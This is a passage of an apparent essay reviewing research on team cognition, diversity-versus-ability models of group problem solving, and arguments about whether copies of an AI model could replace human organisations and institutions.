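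Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Effectiveness*, came closer to a causal test by training members of three-person teams in each other's jobs. Cross-training gave teammates more similar models of how the team should interact, and teammates with more similar models coordinated better and helped each other more. This gives some independent support to Seifert and Hutchins's view that navy crews caught errors partly because sailors had done each other's jobs.

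Team members can agree and still be wrong, as when everyone on the Royal Majesty's bridge believed the incorrect position on the satellite display. In a later simulator study, *Scaling the Quality of Teammates' Mental Models* (2005), Mathieu and colleagues scored mental models for quality as well as agreement, by comparing them with experts' models. Teams did best when their members shared a good model of how the team worked.

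*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies of shared mental models, transactive memory and related measures. After correction for measurement error, team cognition correlated 0.38 with team performance, accounting for roughly 14% of the variation in performance between teams. Part of this relationship remained after controlling for the teams' behaviour and motivation. Performance was more closely related to how knowledge was spread among members than to how similar their knowledge was. A 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, based on over 100 studies, and a 2019 meta-analysis of transactive memory by Bachrach and colleagues also found that teams with better-organised knowledge tended to perform better.

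The radio experiments are much smaller than the meta-analyses, but they are better evidence that knowing who knows what improves a team's performance. Many field studies of transactive memory rely on questionnaires in which team members say whether they trust each other's expertise, and a team that has just succeeded will probably answer more favorably. Combining more of these studies doesn't show that the knowledge caused the success.

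### Groups against the same people working alone

None of these studies compared a team with the same number of people working separately. This comparison matters for the descriptive claim, because three people who never speak to each other still have three chances to find an answer. A three-person team's organisation deserves credit only if the team does better than the best of those three.

Groups often do worse than the same number of people working separately. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, confirmed that people produce more ideas when they brainstorm alone and someone combines their lists, mainly because only one person in a group can speak at a time. When the experimenters put people in separate rooms but made them wait for a light before speaking, their output fell in much the same way, even though nobody was there to judge or distract them.

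Basden, Basden and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Group and Individual Remembering*, found that people who recalled a list together remembered less in total than the same number of people recalling it alone. People each search their memory in their own order, and hearing someone else's answers interrupts that search. The loss disappeared under a division of labour in which each member recalled a separate part of the list.

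*Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) compared groups with individuals on puzzles of varying complexity. Participants had to assign students to rooms, satisfying as many preferences as possible without breaking rules such as keeping certain students apart. The experimenters could make the puzzle more complex, without changing it in any other way, by adding students, rooms and rules. They first tested 1,200 people individually, then randomly assigned people to solve further puzzles either in groups or alone.

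Groups were as fast as the fastest individual working alone and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex puzzles, but not on simple ones. Groups also tried more solutions and explored a wider range of them, and the solutions they found were better than those of all but the highest-scoring individuals. Coordination takes effort in both cases, but the gains outweighed it only on the complex puzzles. This fits Hutchins's observation that one navigator is enough on the open sea, while the approach to a harbour calls for a team. It also supports the suspicion that the growth model's $\lambda$, which stands for losses from coordination and duplicated work, isn't a constant, since the benefit of working together varied with difficulty even among small groups doing one type of puzzle.

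Still, the best individuals found solutions at least as good as the groups did. An organisation that could identify such a person and run many copies of them might do so. Human employers can't, which is one reason they need teams.

### What a few hours in a laboratory leave out

The members of an experimental team have no history together, so none of them has been promoted, has a grudge or remembers how the last crisis went. The radio groups had a week between training and test, whereas a quartermaster spends years moving through the jobs on the bridge. If teams build up their most useful knowledge slowly, short experiments will underestimate how much organisation matters. Kommol and colleagues report a better fit for established groups, which is slight evidence for this.

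Experiments can also err in the opposite direction. Experimenters choose tasks that three strangers can finish in an afternoon and that can be scored, which makes the benefit of organising the work well easier to detect. Comparisons across 21 experiments suggest that a general factor of group ability appears on well-structured tasks but splits into several factors on ill-structured ones. Navigation is mostly well-structured, but research is often ill-structured, so the case for a single measure of group ability is weakest for the work that matters most to an intelligence explosion.

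Experiments also leave out almost everything an institution provides besides its current members. The experimenter, not the students, wrote the radio's instructions, chose the goal, decided who would be in each group and kept the records. In Hutchins's terms, the laboratory is part of the cognitive system, and an experiment that randomises the members while holding the laboratory constant can't measure what the laboratory contributes.

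### Which effects depend on human limits

Several of these effects depend on how human minds work. People brainstorm badly in groups because they can't speak and listen at the same time, and they tend to forget ideas while they wait their turn. When they recall a list together, they miss items because hearing one person's answers disrupts another's attempt to remember. AI agents could write down all their ideas at once and read them afterwards, so there is no reason to expect them to have either problem in the same form. The benefit of reading other people's feelings may also not carry over, at least to teams made only of AI.

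Transactive memory is a mixed case. Suppose a job requires 45 facts and each of three people can retain 15. They can do the job only if they divide up the facts and remember who has which. Someone who could retain all 45 would not need to. The benefit of dividing them therefore depends on how much one member can retain compared with what the job requires. A machine with a larger memory could do larger jobs without dividing up the facts, but a large enough job would still exceed its memory. And if its parts have different tools or different access to information, something has to keep track of which part can do what, however good its memory is.

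*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) gives a more general account that doesn't rest on human psychology. A group has more sensory information, memory, processing capacity and ways to act than any one of its members. The paper derives familiar benefits from these advantages, such as division of labour and the accuracy of pooled guesses, and weighs them against the difficulty of coordinating separate parts. This account implies that both the benefits and the coordination problems should appear in any group of solvers whose members are limited and don't all see the same thing.

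In "hidden profile" experiments, each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by combining the unshared facts. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Hidden-profile groups spent far more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, and they were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

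Simple probability explains part of this. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of entering the discussion. For a fact that all three members know, the chance is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

This calculation applies to any group, human or not, whose members report only a sample of what they know. The bias toward shared facts gets worse as the group grows, because the chance that someone mentions a fact known to everyone keeps rising, while the chance for a fact known to one member stays at 30%.

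The rest of the effect is psychological: people form a preference from the facts they start with, then give less weight to facts that count against it. Some groups therefore choose wrongly even after the decisive information has come out. Better discussion habits might reduce this bias, and a machine might not have it. The sampling problem needs a procedure, such as requiring every member to report all the information they have before anyone argues for an option. The recorder on the ship's bridge that Hutchins studied did something similar by writing down every bearing and saying it aloud, whether or not it seemed important.

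## Mathematical models of diverse groups and groups of copies

Many mathematical models of groups include no assumptions about human psychology, so their conclusions can apply to copies of an AI as well as to people. In the simplest models, solvers answer the same question separately and then combine their answers.

### How shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions

Suppose three solvers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

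$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

If three independent solvers are each wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 21.6%, and eleven such solvers would bring it down to about 8%. Three identical solvers always agree, so voting leaves their error rate at 30%. If three independent solvers are each wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 65%.

Most groups fall somewhere between independent and identical. The correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0 if one solver's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 if they always make the same error. For numerical estimates, such as guesses at a distance, the usual way to combine answers is to average them. If $n$ estimates each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

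$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Comparing the two gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, 100 copies are equivalent to 100/60.4, or about 1.7, independent estimates. Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.6, and no number of copies can exceed $1/\rho$. If the correlation were 0.1, the same 100 copies would be equivalent to about nine. The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, though AI models have shared many of their mistakes in experiments.

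The formula applies to averages, and a vote can behave differently. Suppose that on 60% of questions all the solvers give the same answer, and on the rest they err independently. The correlation is again 0.6. A vote among 100 of them is wrong on about 18% of questions, because the shared answers are still wrong 30% of the time and the majority is almost always right on the rest. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same every time. If every bearing on Hutchins's ship is 2° too high, averaging more bearings doesn't reduce that error.

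Copies are more useful when they do different things. For example, a hundred copies can each search a different filing cabinet, no matter how similar the copies are.

### How a community should divide its researchers

The philosopher Philip Kitcher applied this idea to science in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He asked how a community should divide its members among rival approaches to a problem. If each scientist chooses the approach most likely to succeed, they will all choose the same one, even though the last few to join add very little.

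Take ten researchers and two approaches, of which at most one can work. There is a 60% chance that it is approach A and a 30% chance that it is approach B. If an approach can work, each researcher pursuing it has an independent 50% chance of success. (The figures are invented.) With $n$ researchers on A, the chance that somebody solves the problem is

$$0.6\,(1 - 0.5^{n}) + 0.3\,(1 - 0.5^{10-n})$$

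If all ten work on A, the chance is 60%. If six work on A and four on B, it is 87%. Moving four people to B lowers A's chance of success by less than one percentage point, because the six who remain will almost certainly succeed if A can work.

Kitcher noticed that selfish scientists might divide themselves between approaches better than high-minded ones. Suppose the researchers care only about winning a prize for solving the problem first. The more people work on an approach, the smaller each one's chance of the prize, so some will prefer the less promising approach because it is less crowded. In this example, they settle without any planning at seven on A and three on B, where nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of success is then 86%, close to the best possible.

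The priority rule in science offers such a prize. It gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and none to the runner-up. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the rule suits science because a second discovery of the same thing usually brings society little extra benefit. The rule therefore rewards researchers for roughly what society wants from them. But the race for credit also gives researchers a reason to withhold details from their rivals, as some of the laser builders did, and the calculation above doesn't account for this secrecy.

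### How Hong and Page's solvers search

Kitcher's researchers could all be equally able and think in the same way, because the benefit comes from where they work. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page studied solvers who use different methods on the same problem. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a computer experiment that works as follows:

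1. The computer arranges 2,000 points in a ring and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. The solvers try to find high values.
2. Each solver has three different step lengths, in a fixed order. In some runs the longest possible step is 12 points and in others it is 20.
3. A solver looks ahead by one of its step lengths and moves if the value there is higher. Otherwise it tries the next step length. It stops when all three fail.
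4. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped. They keep taking turns until none of them can find an improvement.

For example, a solver at point 194 with steps of 1, 4 and 11 first checks point 195. If that is no better, it checks point 198. If 198 is better, it moves there and next checks point 209.

A solver's ability is the average value at which it stops, taken over all 2,000 starting points. With steps of up to 12 there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page ranked them all, then compared a group of the best with a group chosen at random. They averaged the scores over 50 trials:

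| Group | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won each time. A group gets stuck only where every member gets stuck, and the best solvers were similar, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The randomly chosen solvers were also nearly as good as the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page report, the scores of all the solvers ranged from 84.3 to 87.3. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if some solvers were far worse than others.

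Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which has four conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver that tries again from where it stopped gets no further.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the search is short of the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of top performers chosen from a much larger random draw. The mathematician Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four possible solutions. The table lists where each solver ends up from each starting point:

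| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best on average, scoring 0.75 against about 0.69 for each of the others. But if it starts at a or b, it ends at b, and so would a thousand copies of it taking turns. Solver 2 can move the search from b to c, and solver 1 can then move it to d. Together they reach d from any starting point.

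### The dispute over the theorem

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. In her counterexample, two solutions have the same value, so a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes the problem.

Thompson considers the corrected theorem trivial, and to show why, she imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by 50 throws almost certainly includes all six. The best 50 from 10,000 throws are almost certainly all copies of the single best solver. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with one of its members, and its conditions guarantee that all six together will find the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes won't. Romaniega adds that the large random group also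 contains the best solver, and that under the same assumptions it always reaches the right answer unanimously, which few real groups do.

Thompson says the theorem can't guide hiring, because an employer can't pick 50 people from six applicants. An AI company can in effect do this, because it can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. The theorem's assumption that copies add nothing then becomes important. Thompson calls this assumption artificial because it rules out dividing the work intelligently. Romaniega gives the example of 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working on a very hard problem. The theorem's assumptions imply that they would do no better than one Tao, but they could split the problem up, or one could continue where another left off.

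Thompson also denies that the theorem explains the experiment on the ring. With steps of up to 20, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest point is among the next 20 points. The chance of that is about 1%, so the theorem's condition that some solver can always improve the solution nearly always fails.

Thompson thinks the random groups did well because they were random, since randomness often improves algorithms. When she ran the experiment with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects most of her criticisms but considers her discussion of randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original interpretation and says the dispute shows that diversity needs clearer definitions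 and measures.

The groups Thompson lists from her own run support Singer. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers' step lengths position by position, so it treats a solver with steps of 10, 6 and 17 as completely different from one with steps of 17, 10 and 6. Both were in Thompson's group of the ten best, but they get stuck at the same points, because the order of the steps affects a solver's route but not whether it can leave a given point.

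It is more informative to count the different step lengths in each group. Thompson's ten best solvers have 10 between them, and her ten random solvers have 19 of the possible 20. A group with $m$ step lengths gets stuck only at a point that is at least as high as the $m$ points it can see from there. The average value of such a point is

$$100 \times \frac{m+1}{m+2}$$

This gives 91.7 for 10 step lengths and 95.2 for 19. Actual scores should be somewhat higher than these averages because searches are more likely to end at the higher sticking points, and Hong and Page's scores are higher, at 93.52 and 96.08. A group could be as diverse as possible by their measure while using only ten step lengths, whereas ten random solvers use about 16 on average. Thompson doesn't list her maximally diverse groups, but using so few step lengths could explain why they did badly.

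The same reasoning weakens the case for needing a group. One solver with all 20 step lengths would get stuck at the same points as a group whose members had all 20 between them. The group has an advantage only because the rules limit each solver to three step lengths. People have similar limits, but a machine might master many more methods. In this model, at least, a single system can contain the diversity of a group, as the replication claim requires.

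*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the ring model and a related one, and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Barrett (2025) defends the theorem in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, arguing that critics were wrong to dismiss it as irrelevant to real democracies.

### When less communication helps

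Hong and Page's solvers always know whether a solution is better than the last one, but researchers often have to judge from noisy evidence. It then matters who hears about which results, which Kevin Zollman modelled in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

Zollman's model resembles a group of doctors choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion of the new treatment. In every round, each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better, then revises their opinion by the rules of probability, based on their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to. He compared communities in which everyone saw everyone's results with rings in which each member saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected communities agreed sooner but were more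 likely to settle on the worse treatment.

The doctors went wrong because only those who favour the new treatment produce evidence about it. Suppose the new treatment cures 55% of patients and the old one 50%. In a trial of 20 patients, the new one will cure fewer than ten about a quarter of the time. If everybody hears of a few such trials early on, they may all give up on the new treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, poor results spread slowly enough that some doctors may still be testing the new treatment when better results arrive.

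The history of stomach ulcers, as described in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026), seems to fit this pattern. An influential study in 1954 appeared to rule out bacteria as a cause, and research on the idea almost stopped. A few people kept pursuing it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. The paper uses these models to argue for teams of differently built AI systems.

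Zollman found in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that stubbornness can also protect a community, because scientists with strong opinions keep testing an approach after others would have dropped it. But if stubborn scientists also hear little from each other, they may take far too long to agree.

Limiting communication helps in fewer cases than the first results suggested. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the model's settings and found that sparse networks did better only in a narrow range, when the problem was hard because the treatments were nearly equal, the experiments small and the scientists few. Elsewhere, full communication was about as accurate and faster. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2019), Frey and Šešelja replaced some of Zollman's simplifying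 assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the conditions.

Hutchins had reached a similar result with a different method, the simulation behind his conclusion that more communication isn't always better. It models each person as a small neural network whose units stand for hypotheses about a situation. Compatible hypotheses strengthen each other, and conflicting ones weaken each other. Each network therefore settles on one coherent interpretation and then tends to keep it despite evidence against it, which is a form of confirmation bias. When the networks communicate, an active hypothesis in one strengthens the same hypothesis in the others.

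Hutchins varied how strongly the networks influenced each other and when they began to communicate. If they influenced each other strongly from the start, they all quickly settled on the same interpretation, and the group showed worse confirmation bias than a single network. If each network settled on an interpretation before communicating, the group could contain more than one interpretation, but the networks might never converge.

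The doctors in Zollman's model go wrong because they stop collecting evidence, whereas the networks in Hutchins's model receive the evidence but give it too little weight. Early and complete communication can lead to errors in both models, so the danger doesn't depend on one mechanism. Neither model shows how often this happens in a real laboratory.

### An error in a model of research

A simulation can also be wrong in ways that its readers can't see. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon represented a research topic as a landscape with two hills. Each location is an approach to the topic, and its height is the importance of what researchers would learn there. Some simulated scientists, called followers, preferred approaches that had already worked for others, while others, called mavericks, avoided any approach already tried.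 The mavericks did far better, and adding a few to a population of followers improved the results. Weisberg and Muldoon took this as a reason for a community to contain both types.

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (a different Thompson) re-examined the model six years after the original article came out. They identified errors behind its conclusions, including a mismatch between the rule the article gave for followers and the rule the program ran. They argued that the model hadn't shown any benefit from dividing the work between the two types, and that deliberately seeking new approaches isn't always the best way to search.

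Correct code wouldn't show that the model resembles science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* notes that sociologists tended to check such simulations against empirical studies, while philosophers followed a tradition of highly idealised models. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity* questions the assumption in many of these models that scientists with the same evidence will agree on how good each approach is. Real scientists may disagree about what makes an approach valuable.

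A model can show that a mechanism is possible. Hong and Page's result describes one kind of problem for which choosing the best individuals fails, so it refutes the belief that choosing them is always right. Many people draw that conclusion from cases like the relay team with which the philosopher Mayo-Wilson compares Hong and Page's solvers, where a coach would obviously pick the fastest runners. To find out whether a particular laboratory has the kind of problem Hong and Page describe, someone would have to observe where its members get stuck and whether their colleagues can help.

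### What copies of one AI model could gain

Page's *Making the Difference* distinguishes spreading risk, as an investor does by buying several shares, from combining different tools, which produces the gains in his problem-solving model. Kitcher's division of labour spreads risk like a portfolio, so it needs only solvers who work on different approaches. Copies of an AI model could do this without competing for credit, because a single planner could assign six copies to one approach and four to another.

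The copies might still gain less than people would. In the example of the ten researchers, if copies working on the same approach always succeed or fail together, putting all ten on A gives a 30% chance of success, because A has a 60% chance of being workable and the copies have a 50% chance of making it work. Dividing them between A and B raises this to 45%. The proportional gain is similar to the one people get, but the chance of success is still well below their 87%. One copy on each approach would do as well as all ten.

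The planner also has to know what the approaches are. Kitcher's calculation starts with a list of them, but in research somebody has to think of each one. If the planner is another copy of the same model, it may overlook the same approaches as the other copies.

Hong and Page's gain requires solvers that search differently, so a group of exact copies wouldn't produce it. Copies of a language model can behave differently, because their output is partly random and their operators can give them different instructions, tools or documents. These differences might act like different step lengths on the ring, or they might change only the order in which the copies try the same few ideas, in which case the copies would still get stuck in the same places. We can't work out from the mathematics which is more likely, so researchers have to test actual models.

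Limiting communication wouldn't help copies that start with the same opinion. Zollman's rings work because some doctors begin by favouring the new treatment. If every copy begins by favouring the old one, none tests the new one, however little they communicate. A planner would have to order some of them to test a treatment they expect to be worse.

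## Arguments for and against an AI system replacing an institution

A planner that assigns copies of an AI model to different approaches already does part of a research director's job. Some writers think AI could take over the rest of the organisation. Others argue that even very capable machines would need human institutions, and some expect people and machines to form new ones together.

Replacing an institution is close to what some researchers mean by superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines it as a system that, in about a tenth of the time, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A system that met this definition could do a large laboratory's thinking, so the dispute is about whether anyone can build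 one and what it would still need from people.

### Replacing an organisation's members with copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general argument for this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). His premises are that a group can outperform each of its members, as firms and scientific communities do, and that more members or better organisation can improve a group. He concludes that a large, well-organised group might vastly outperform any existing mind or institution, even if none of its members was exceptional. He calls this collective superintelligence. He expects it to do best on problems that divide easily into parts, and suggests that a group might become a single mind if its members were integrated closely enough.

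In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that engineers will one day scan particular human brains in enough detail to run them as software. Each copy would have the skills of the person scanned, and employers would compete to use the most productive ones. Hanson concludes that copies of a few hundred people would do most of the work in an economy that might double every month or so. He expects the copies to form teams, firms and cities, so they would replace the human members of institutions but keep much of the organisation.

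The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), makes a similar argument about descendants of today's language models:

1. AI systems will be able to do basically anything a person can do.
2. Their owners will be able to copy them, along with their unwritten know-how, for little more than the cost of computing power.
3. The copies will be able to give each other everything they learn.
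4. A firm made up of such workers will therefore grow, coordinate and improve much faster than a human firm.

Dwarkesh's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees and depends on filtered reports. Copies of an AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, and a central copy could absorb what the others learned. The owners could also copy a whole team that worked well together. Dwarkesh gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

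### How copying and merging compare with human organisation

Copying an AI system saves the most money when many workers need the same skill. To use invented figures, suppose a firm needs 1,000 engineers and each costs $200,000 to train, or $200 million in total. If training an AI system to the same standard costs 100 times as much as training one engineer, the firm pays $20 million once, or $20,000 per copy, plus running costs. If only three people in the firm need the skill, training them costs $600,000, while training the AI system still costs $20 million. Copying is therefore a weaker argument for replacing people whose knowledge is specific to one office or machine.

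Running costs are likely to matter less over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They warn that newer systems may need much more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

| Problem | Human organisation | Organisation of copies | Remaining difficulty |
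|---|---|---|---|
| Getting more workers with a rare skill | Hires or trains each person | Copies one trained system | The original has to acquire the skill |
| Passing on experience | Uses reports, meetings and apprenticeship | Shares full records or updates every copy | A lesson from one office may be wrong for another |
| Keeping workers to the same goal | Uses pay, supervision and promotion | Gives every copy the same goal | An error in the goal affects every copy |
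| Reproducing a good team | Has to build new working relationships | Copies the whole team | New work may need a different team |

Hanson's copies would get their tacit knowledge from the people whose brains the engineers scanned. A model trained on documents would have to get it some other way, and copying the model wouldn't add any. If nobody has taught the original to build a working TEA laser, a million copies will start with the same misleading circuit diagram. The copies could try a million variations at once, but only if they had enough workshops.

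Merging what copies of an AI system know could reduce uncertainty absorption, the loss of evidence as conclusions pass up an organisation, because a central AI system could read every engineer's full notes. Dwarkesh suggests several ways to merge this knowledge, including sharing the copies' internal representations and editing the model directly. He also suggests explicit summaries, but these would lose information much as NASA's summaries did.

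Even a complete record of decisions may not be enough to learn from. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not reveal the causal information needed to make good ones. For example, a log may show that a manager cut prices and sales then rose. If the manager had heard that a competitor was closing but never recorded it, an AI system that learned from the log might cut prices in the wrong circumstances.

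Communicating less may also have some value. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's idea that people form general concepts partly because they can exchange so little information. In a note to his essay, Dwarkesh similarly considers making AI workers communicate in separate symbols, because having to compress a thought can improve it. The benefit is speculative, but it fits Hutchins's simulations, in which networks that influenced each other strongly from the start reinforced one another's mistakes.

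Dwarkesh, following the writer Gwern Branwen, thinks an automated firm couldn't judge its success entirely from the inside and would need a slower outside test of whether its plans worked, which markets provide through profit and loss. He also expects shareholders to find it harder to supervise managers who know vastly more than they do. His argument that machines could replace everyone inside a firm therefore doesn't extend to the institutions around it.

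### Whether machines would still need the wider economy

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the usual picture of an AI improving itself leaves out most of what improves machines. In his view, an enormous system of people and tools already designs each new generation of technology, and removing one bottleneck in that system exposes others. If a million times as many agents worked on software, for example, progress would soon depend on chip production and energy. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

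His main example is Intel, which he takes from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and better chips give it better computers for designing the next ones. This loop has existed for decades and includes calculations no person could do. Yet Naam observed in 2010 that Intel's percentage growth had slowed as the company got bigger.

A simple calculation shows why speeding up one stage may not be enough. Suppose a new chip takes 12 months to design and another 12 to put into production. If AI made the design instantaneous, a new chip would still take 12 months, so progress would only double in speed. In general, if a fraction $s$ of the time goes on work that AI can speed up, the greatest possible gain is

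$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

When $s$ is 0.9, progress can be at most ten times as fast. AI might raise $s$ by finding ways to automate or shorten the factory work too, so the limit isn't permanent.

Intel is a poor precedent in one important respect, because its chips made engineers more productive but couldn't produce more engineers. AI systems that did the engineers' work could design better chips, which would run more AI systems. Intel's history shows that a feedback loop can slow down, but not what happens when the loop also adds workers. Vinding accepts that world economic growth has sped up sharply before and could again, though he thinks recent trends make this less likely.

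Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from techne, a broader problem-solving ability that includes using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, but techne has improved enormously and varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They infer that machines would probably take a long time to overtake human techne, and that human organisations could therefore control AI.

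For a machine that improves at a steady rate, the argument from variation is that passing from the least capable person to the most capable would take longer if the two were far apart. But the time also depends on how fast the machine improves. The machine can also start with the tools people already have, so it doesn't have to develop human techniques from scratch.

The science-fiction author Ted Chiang is sceptical of programs that design ever better versions of themselves, according to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, not in individual brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, that the program AlphaGo Zero had surpassed humanity's accumulated knowledge of the board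 game Go by playing against itself for three days.

### Whether undocumented know-how keeps people necessary

Vinding's case for dependence is stronger when he discusses the work people do. In a passage quoted in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, he says that most of what people do in the economy isn't written down anywhere, such as knowing which knobs to turn on an oil rig or how to read faces. If this knowledge comes only from trial and error, a machine can't expand the economy without working with the people who have it.

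Sotala finds this less convincing than it once was. He thinks tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which AI is good at when it has enough examples. DeepMind's software had improved the efficiency of power use in Google's data centres by 15%, even though engineers had already optimised them heavily. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said the company might ask for more sensors where the software lacked information.

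A business can also reorganise the work so that the old know-how no longer matters. Sotala gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software arranges goods in a way that makes little sense to people and directs workers to them. Remembering where everything used to be would give a worker no advantage. Satellite receivers likewise replaced much of the navigation team's work by finding a ship's position without taking bearings.

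These examples involve frequent, measurable results. A data centre's power use quickly shows whether a change helped, but NASA had only 24 shuttle flights to learn from before the Challenger disaster. Sotala cites a 2016 rule of thumb that a system needed at least 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task. Language models can now learn many tasks from far fewer, but they still need feedback on their errors. Learning from rare disasters is therefore harder to automate than reading faces, although people learn slowly from them too.

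Machines might also need people at first but not later. Sotala discusses a scenario by the engineer J. Storrs Hall in which AI systems trade with people until there are enough of them to trade mainly with each other. For a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, waiting an hour for a human's answer would be equivalent to a person waiting six weeks. Hall imagined an AI community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months. Sotala notes that the speed advantage applies only to mental work, so the machines might keep buying manufactured goods from people for much longer.

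### Language models as a kind of institution

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) compare language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. They reject the idea that a language model is an independent mind that might overtake people. A price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, a government form reduces a family's circumstances to categories that an official can use, and a language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into something people can question. All three summaries are useful but leave things out.

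On this account, a tax office that handed its work to a language model would be replacing one social technology with another. The model might serve taxpayers better or worse than the office, but it would still draw on what people had written and would need new material as the world changed. This supports a modest form of the dependence claim, but it doesn't show that people must keep working in the office, since the model could use people's writing whether or not they worked there.

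The comparison also fits some systems better than others. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and reward good results, have begun to use as much computing power as training on general text, or more. A system that learns from its own attempts does more than condense what people wrote, although its designers still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, at least for now.

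### Mixed societies and varied collectives

James Evans later extended the social view with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, because the accounting system could do more than he could. Language models inherit the products of this social intelligence, and some seem to reason by simulating debates internally. Evans and colleagues conclude from this that AI will grow through mixed societies of people and machines, much as a city grows.

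Evans and colleagues expect AI agents to split into copies, divide up a task and then recombine. They also think that institutions depend more on roles than on particular people. A court, for example, needs a judge, lawyers and a jury, whoever they are. This partly supports replication, because a machine might fill some of the roles. But they want people to remain in these institutions because they think no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it isn't evidence that the machines would work badly without them. The historical argument has a similar weakness, because the scribe and his colleagues couldn't copy themselves or merge their memories.

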